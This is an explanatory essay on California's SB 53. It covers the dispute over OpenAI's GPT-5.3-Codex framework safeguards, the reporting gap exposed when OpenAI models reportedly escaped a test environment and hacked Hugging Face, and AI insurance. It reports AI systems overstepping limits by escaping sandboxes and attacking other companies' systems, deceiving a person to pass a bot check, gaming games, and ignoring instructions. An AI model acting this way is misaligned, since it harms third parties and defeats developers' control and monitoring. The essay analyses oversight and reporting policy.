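California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer (one above the law's compute and revenue thresholds) to define for itself which levels of capability are dangerous, publish those definitions in a safety framework and follow that framework. The first public dispute about this duty began about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and explained what it had meant. No enforcement action appears to have followed, so OpenAI's interpretation of its own rule has stood.

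### How developers define the levels

A capability level describes something dangerous that a model could do, or help somebody do, and commits the developer to safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capabilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while Critical ones create a new kind of threat. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These are the cybersecurity levels in shortened form:

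| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Tighten security; add safeguards against misuse before public release; add safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

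Misuse means that a person uses the model to do harm. Misalignment means that the model itself pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

To judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates it may have. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The tests are proxy evaluations, because staff can't, for example, let a model attack a real power station to see whether it succeeds.

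Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, take their name from the biosafety levels used in laboratories. By 2025, each level was a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed the next set. One threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Acting before the evidence is in

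If a developer waits for proof that its model can help build a weapon, the proof may come too late. Tests can also miss abilities that users later draw out. Both companies have therefore applied safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had a dangerous capability.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. It said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for ASL-3, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It did rule out the need for ASL-4. Anthropic therefore chose the ASL-3 protections while still uncertain whether the model required them.

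News coverage left out some of that uncertainty. Axios reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it was classifying it as Level 3 on a four-point scale, which made the level sound like a rating of the model rather than a set of safeguards. Time was more careful and quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explaining that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, later linked to the Time article in a briefing on SB 53, but the briefing said that multiple companies had stated that their models "pose updated risks of enabling biological threats".

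OpenAI used similar wording on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the safety report published with the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said that for the first time it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

The tests could rule out High capability but could not confirm it. OpenAI used hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. It regards excelling on all three as necessary for High capability but not sufficient, so a model that does so may or may not be High.

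Test results can also leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. If both made three attempts at each of the same 34 challenges, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to luck. The difference was clearer in the simulated attacks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor completed 8. But a scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials, so a model with a 10% chance per trial would pass 81% of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the model can reliably attack networks, though this scoring is a sensible way to look for danger.

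OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless described the model as the first to hit "high" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported on release day that, in OpenAI's view, the model had crossed a new level of cybersecurity risk. Both left out the qualifier "cannot rule out", so the reporter is not solely to blame for its loss.

### What SB 53 makes binding

*SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the bill as it stood in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The bill requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer approaches capability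 thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally.

The law doesn't specify how demanding any of this must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. But once a company has made a commitment, it must keep it or change it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

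A developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement to the public about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework either. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

That exception fits technical claims fairly well. A researcher who honestly reports a careful test shouldn't be penalized if a better test later gives a different answer. But the exception covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework might be excused for saying it complied and still have broken the separate duty to comply.

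In July 2025, legislators planned to make developers disclose much more about their thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its analysis that month that publishing thresholds would let outside experts test a model against the same standard and check the developer's report. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to amendments that would have required developers to publish them, but the September bill kept only part of that requirement.

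| Subject | Agreed in July 2025 | September 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Report those used for catastrophic risks and dangerous capabilities | Describe how the developer defines and assesses them |
| Results | Publish the threshold tests, their results and the reasoning | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| First crossing of certain thresholds | Report it to the attorney general | No such duty |
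| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

If the July version had passed, GPT-5.3-Codex might have led to the first report of a threshold crossing. But OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, because it had only failed to rule out a crossing. The amendment referred to a model that "crosses" a threshold and, at least as the committee described it, had no rule for inconclusive results.

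### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the complaint and the company's reply. Midas argued that High cybersecurity capability triggered a duty to have safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment.

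The framework's wording is slightly narrower than that. It requires those safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use by OpenAI's staff, and sets a separate misuse requirement for public release. The worry is that a model skilled at hacking could disable the systems that monitor it inside the company.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex by reviewing it after the fact, and wrote in the system card that this gave some evidence of a low propensity for misalignment. But it also acknowledged that such monitoring does not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the framework required safeguards at the High standard, OpenAI had come close to conceding that it didn't have them.

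OpenAI's defence was that the framework did not yet require the safeguards. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had recently realised the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to clarify this in a later version.

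The two readings give different answers in only one case:

| Is cyber capability High? | Is long-range autonomy present? | Safeguards required if High is enough | Safeguards required if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | **Yes** | **No** |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The text partly supports each side. The framework's main table describes risks in one column and lists safeguards in the next. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model could escape its controls. The safeguard column requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy.

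Another part of the framework supports Midas. OpenAI lists claims it could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. That suggests that an argument about lack of autonomy belongs in a safeguards report, and it would be odd if the same argument also removed the need for the report.

OpenAI's best support is in a table of capabilities that it is still studying. For long-range autonomy, the table lists a plan to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any area. That reads most naturally as a rule for models that have both long-range autonomy and a High or Critical capability. But it may only extend to biology a duty that already applied to cybersecurity models. OpenAI could also argue that a safeguard against an implausible route to harm would serve no purpose,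 because its method for choosing safeguards starts with the plausible ways that harm could occur.

The Midas reading seems better to me, because readers would expect to find a requirement's conditions in the requirements column. It also isn't only hindsight. When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published online, said it "probably" required misalignment safeguards for High cybersecurity models in large-scale internal use. The word "probably" also gives OpenAI's claim of ambiguity some credibility.

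Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, thought the documents were clear. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its framework nor updated it before the release. Under the law, OpenAI could easily have updated the framework by inserting "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" in the safeguards column and publishing a justification. Critics would have objected, but the framework's requirements would have been much clearer.

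### "Did not demonstrate" and "lacks"

Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company's spokesperson told Fortune that it "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nolan's article also paraphrased OpenAI's position as a belief that the model "lacks this autonomy", which is a claim about the model itself rather than about how it did in some tests.

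How far the first supports the second depends on how often the tests would detect autonomy that was really there. Suppose a model is as likely as not to have it. The tests detect it in 60% of the models that have it and report it wrongly in 10% of those that don't. After a negative result, the chance that the model has it anyway is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times0.9}\approx 31\%$$

If the tests caught 95% of autonomous models, the chance would fall to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI could not supply real ones. It wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and "had to lean on proxy evaluations", such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line.

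The other evidence was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, found that it was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Midas added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But when the security company Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of multi-stage attack scenarios under realistic constraints, the model solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions.

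OpenAI's two conclusions are also hard to reconcile. It couldn't rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough actions to realise a High-level threat without human direction, and gives a cyberattack as an example. The definitions don't match exactly, since an automated operation might still need a person to direct it. But a company that is unsure whether a model can automate cyber operations should normally be unsure whether it has long-range autonomy.

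OpenAI treated the cybersecurity capability as present because it couldn't rule it out, but treated the autonomy capability as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had handled autonomy the way it handled cybersecurity, both readings of the framework would have required the safeguards unless OpenAI could show that the autonomy capability was absent.

The question came up again in July 2026, after two later OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the models had operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The break-in makes the missing test for autonomy look like a serious omission, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

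It also started a new argument over whether the later models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought they plainly had, but noted that the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which those used in the break-in might not satisfy. That requirement applies to only one of the two ways a model can reach Critical. The other requires a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal, so the answer could depend on what counts as "novel" and "hardened". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the level, but promised a technical report after its review.

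### Did anyone enforce the rule?

The California attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. After the July break-in, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The attorneys general cited consumer-protection and privacy laws, which are much older than any law on frontier AI.

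An enforcement case would first have had to settle whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that the law made binding. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had adopted it by 5 February. If it had, violating the Preparedness Framework would not automatically have violated the duty to comply. A misleading statement about the older framework could still have been unlawful, because the first false-statement rule covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk.

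OpenAI had good reason to write a second document, because SB 53 defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework adopts figures close to the law's. For cybersecurity, however, it repeats the old definitions of High and Critical nearly word for word as Tier 2 and Tier 3 but leaves out the specific consequences, so Tier 2 doesn't trigger misalignment safeguards and Tier 3 doesn't halt development. Instead, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable.

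### When the law adopts the company's meaning

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how organisations shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them, a process she called legal endogeneity. Her main example in *Working Law* (2016) was employment discrimination. Congress banned discrimination without specifying in detail how employers should prevent it, so employers created policies, training and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers came to treat these as signs of compliance, and eventually judges did too, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. In a 2011 study of about 1,000 federal court opinions, Edelman and her colleagues found that this deference had grown over the decades.

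SB 53 shortens that process because the statute itself adopts the company's document. Edelman's work suggests checking whether companies write their compliance documents to be easy to satisfy, and whether officials accept those documents as proof of safety.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, so its summary is not neutral, but OpenAI's newer framework shows much the same pattern. In both cases, the law obliges the company to follow the less specific of its two documents.

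In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. The pause was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could presumably drop it without changing the framework that bound it in California. One reason for the change, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, the people who run the tests have a strong incentive not to find dangerous capabilities if finding them would stop a company's work while its rivals carry on.

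The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitment and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Numbers would help with some disputes, but they wouldn't have settled the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about whether a second condition applied. xAI's experience is another warning about numerical limits. In August 2025, it set a limit of 50% on how often a deployed model could lie on the MASK benchmark. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit, but if that figure came from 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would be about three points in either direction.

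The EU gives officials a larger role. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Signatories still write their own risk tiers, but they should normally define them by capability, make them measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories must also give their full framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can question it, but the public may see only a summary.

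The Code also requires signatories to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. The Code led the company to include harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which doubles as its public summary for the Code. But the entry describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory" and, unlike those for the other three risks, defines no tiers, so the company has yet to set a threshold for harmful manipulation.

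Edelman's worry therefore looks justified for the way companies write their frameworks. No court has publicly ruled on one of these frameworks, so it is unknown whether judges will defer to them. Companies also try to influence the law directly. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California in August 2026 to extend it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the extension could also create an obstacle for competitors.

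### What self-written rules are good for

Legislators would probably have written worse capability thresholds than the companies did. OpenAI drew its distinction between finding one software flaw and sustaining an attack across a network by studying past incidents and running its own simulations, and it had to add harder scenarios with several releases in less than a year. Few state employees could do that work. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that SB 53 is better for not being prescriptive, because technologists are better placed than officials to develop standards for such a fast-changing technology.

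Rules that companies write for themselves also produce evidence for later laws. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) defends SB 53 on this ground. Companies disclose how they manage risk, government bodies check what they can, and legislators learn what a stricter rule should contain. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, outsiders could compare the framework with the system card only because OpenAI had published both. The comparison revealed a badly drafted condition and a capability that the company couldn't yet measure.

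This defence depends on somebody using the evidence. In February, Midas did the checking with no power to demand documents, and OpenAI decided the answer. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would at least have someone independent examine such questions. Gallagher goes further and draws a comparison with company accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. That arrangement would eventually be better, but AI researchers agree far less about how to measure autonomy than accountants do about how to count money.

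Legislators could address the problem that GPT-5.3-Codex exposed with a smaller change, by giving an ambiguous commitment its more protective meaning until the developer publishes a correction. Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have made it clearer. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for safety frameworks, and a judge might hesitate to impose a penalty over an unclear sentence. With such a rule, OpenAI could still have chosen the narrower rule for its own framework, but it would have had to publish that choice before relying on it.

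## Why did the first AI break-ins fall outside California's incident law?

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most kinds count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one has reported a death or injury, so OpenAI probably didn't have to tell California. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and none of these events triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The July 2025 version of the bill might well have covered OpenAI's case, but legislators then narrowed it to meet industry objections.

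### What researchers mean by losing control

Researchers usually say that a developer has lost control of a model when the model acts outside the developer's limits and the developer can't direct or stop it. Definitions vary, but this one doesn't require harm. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which nearly 100 experts prepared, reserved the term "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. By that standard the break-in was a near miss, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down.

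California's legislators had examples of the broad meaning available to them. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described loss of control as models operating "in harmful ways" without a human overseer's direct control, but its examples had harmed nobody. One model drove a boat in circles in a racing game to collect points, another hacked its opponent at chess, and GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision so that a person would help it past a test meant to block bots.

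SB 53 makes a much smaller group of events reportable: "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". None of the committee's examples would qualify.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, builds part of its incident list on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

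- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

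The table compares the enacted law's four kinds of critical safety incident with the bill as it stood on 8 July 2025, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month. Model weights are a model's trained parameters.

| Incident | July 2025 bill | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or removes model weights without authority | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
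| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of the model | Only if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

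A frontier developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Some public descriptions of the law omit or broaden the injury condition. A California State Senate press release on the bill listed "loss of model control" among the reportable incidents without mentioning injury. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that companies must generally report when a loss of control leads to "injuries or damages". The reference to damages is closer to the July 2025 bill than to the law, which counts property damage only under the catastrophic-risk category, with its billion-dollar minimum.

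### How the bill changed in the summer of 2025

Legislators narrowed the incident categories between the committee's July hearing and the 5 September version of the bill. According to the committee's September analysis, they did this "to address opposition concerns" and limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". That description fits the change to the model weights category, but the loss of control category already required harm, and legislators made that requirement stricter by removing property damage.

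According to the same analysis, legislators merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The July version of the bill defined a dangerous capability as something a model was able to do, such as conducting or assisting in a cyberattack. The final law instead lists things a model does in the course of a catastrophe. The list no longer includes assisting in a cyberattack, and it covers conducting one only if there is no meaningful human oversight. One change widened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50.

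Industry groups had asked for much of this. In letters the committee quoted in July, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups called the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and dangerous capabilities "vague and contradictory". They wanted legislators to unify the terms and focus on risks that only advanced AI creates. They also objected that a developer couldn't be expected to report incidents in systems other companies had built on its model. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, feared that companies would be investigated for what a model might enable rather than "what it has demonstrably done".

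The request to unify the terms leads fairly directly to "dangerous capabilities" being folded into another term. The link to the injury test is weaker, because the letters complain about the incident definitions without explicitly asking for such a test, although Chamber of Progress's preference for demonstrated harm suggests it would favor one. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

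### Did the Hugging Face break-in qualify?

Three of the four categories are fairly easy to rule out. There is no public report that anyone gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's model weights, and such access is reportable only if it leads to injury, which didn't happen here. The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, but nobody has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. OpenAI also lost control of the models in the ordinary sense of the words, and the only reason this doesn't qualify is that nobody was injured.

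Under the July 2025 wording, the loss of control might have been reportable. Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the intrusion, and a lawyer could argue that the cost of doing so counted as damage to its "rights in money or property".

The best remaining argument for a duty to report is that the models deceived their developer, because this kind of incident requires no injury. The break-in arguably showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the models attacked another company autonomously and a similar attack on a different target could do far more damage. It is less clear that the models deceived OpenAI. Getting past a barrier isn't the same as misleading the people who built it, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes no attempt to mislead them. If OpenAI later found that the models had hidden their activity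 from its monitoring, it would find it much harder to argue that the incident wasn't reportable.

KQED gives another reason why the law didn't apply, stating that it "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The statute doesn't support this. It excludes evaluations only in its category on deception, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply even within that category unless the test was also meant to tempt the models into deceiving OpenAI.

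The rest of the statute is also written to include incidents inside a company. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model, and an incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. If a model under evaluation had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the developer would have had to report the incident.

Amending the law to delete the exclusion for evaluations would leave the injury test in place, so the same break-in would probably still go unreported.

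State officials reached the same conclusion as KQED, saying the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That seems right on the public facts, though there is some doubt about deception. Hugging Face could still have told the state, because the reporting portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts reports from the public. But the law doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to review public reports.

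### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would probably have covered the break-in. It would have required developers to report certain events, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. These events were reportable if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when no harm had occurred. The wording closely followed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September 2025, the committee told California's legislators that the New York bill and SB 53 defined incidents similarly, but by then only SB 53 counted a loss of control as an incident solely when it caused injury.

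New York also gave developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. A 2026 amendment moved New York's RAISE Act closer to California's model. It appears to have replaced the broader incident definition with one like California's, so New York probably now has much the same gap.

The EU's AI Act also requires harm, but it covers a wider range and sets no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering the July break-in because it sets a five-day deadline for initial reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which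 a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

These rules apply less clearly to a model still being tested than to one already on sale in Europe, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model.

### Proposals to change California's law

In July, Wiener told KQED he still thought SB 53 was strong, and that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. By September, Pho reported, he was saying the governor should have accepted the original draft. He also joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in calling the break-in a "warning shot" and asking AI companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

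Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web. Because of the word "could", such conduct would count even if it caused no actual harm. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models getting around a developer's internal controls. But its definition of a serious incident covers only threats to other companies' systems. Shortly before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had revealed that another model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. That escape might not count under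 OpenAI's wording, because posting to a public site doesn't necessarily bypass anyone's security.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a shutdown mechanism from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, call for independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's summary (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The summary doesn't give a new definition of an incident. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra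 Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### Should a law wait for harm?

An injury test is practical because officials can usually establish whether somebody was hurt, whereas researchers still disagree about what counts as losing control. It also keeps trivial reports away from a small office. If a developer ran 200,000 test sessions a week and its model tried to get around a restriction in one of every thousand, a law covering every attempt would produce 200 reports a week from that company, many of them about minor incidents such as cheating at chess.

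The disadvantage is that the state learns very little until something goes badly wrong. If one escape in 200 injures somebody, on average 199 escapes will go unreported before the first report. The injury test also depends heavily on luck. The same behavior by the same model would have to be reported if the model happened to break into a hospital and a patient died.

Leaving out these break-ins is a poor fit for a law meant to collect evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the summary may not include the best-known AI incident of 2026.

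Aviation authorities have long learned from near misses as well as crashes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

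The system's staff look for hazards in the reports and alert those who can fix them. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a hazard is. Nobody can say exactly how much of aviation's later safety record is due to the system, but it gives other airlines a chance that TWA didn't have to learn from a near miss. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes something similar for AI, in which developers would share safety-critical information with one another as well as with governments. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, from the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, compares the public incident registry suggested in the 2025 California Report with those used in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

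SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of public records, but it doesn't protect developers from penalties in return for reporting. A company might therefore hesitate to report a near miss that could reveal a breach of its safety framework.

US aviation also has compulsory reports, and these answer the worry about legal certainty better than the voluntary system does. Federal rules require aircraft operators to notify the accident investigators immediately of certain listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. The operator doesn't have to decide how close the event came to disaster. California could add a similar event to SB 53:

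> A frontier model, including one under development or test, gains access to a computer system outside the environment to which its developer has confined it.

A developer could usually check this from its logs. The wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in and the GitHub escape, but not failed attempts or cheating at chess. I think it would be a better trigger than bodily injury for this kind of event. It would miss an agent that does damage using access its owner deliberately gave it, so the law would still need its existing categories.

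## How do insurance policies define and price AI failure?

Some insurance policies cover AI failure, and others exclude it. Performance cover pays when a model misses an agreed figure, such as catching 98% of fraudulent transactions. Exclusions added to ordinary liability policies remove cover for any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, even if the AI worked as intended. The agreed figure is measurable, but it doesn't show which errors the model made or how much they cost. The exclusions contain no measurement, and no court appears to have ruled on them yet.

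### A guarantee with an insurer behind it

In February 2026, the insurer Mosaic and Munich Re, a company that mainly insures other insurers, launched cover for businesses that sell AI models. The seller guarantees its customer a level of performance, and the insurer pays what the seller owes if the model falls short. The limit is 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026).

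Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave three examples of performance guarantees in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A valuation model might be guaranteed to price properties within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system to detect 95% of defects, and a fraud detector to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. These figures are only illustrations. The parties agree on a figure for each model and write it into the policy.

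Munich Re's *aiSure* page calls the structure "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays when a measurement crosses a set threshold, such as rainfall below a stated amount in a farmer's policy, and nobody has to investigate who was at fault. The Mosaic cover is similar but not fully parametric because, as Bertram explains, it reimburses what the seller owes under its contract.

### Pricing a 98% guarantee

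Suppose a vendor guarantees a bank that its detector will catch 98% of frauds, and they check this every quarter against 1,000 known frauds. The detector's true rate is 98.5%, so it is better than promised. It will miss 15 frauds in an average quarter, but it breaches the guarantee whenever it misses 21 or more. If X is the number of misses:

$$\Pr(X\ge 21)=\sum_{k=21}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}(0.015)^k(0.985)^{1000-k}\approx 0.08$$

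The insurer would therefore pay in about 8% of quarters, or one in twelve, for a model that is as good as the vendor said. A worse detector, with a true rate of 97.5%, would pass by luck about 18% of the time. Both figures assume that misses are independent. If one gang finds a trick that works and uses it forty times, the misses will cluster, and the detector that is as good as the vendor said will fail in more than 8% of quarters.

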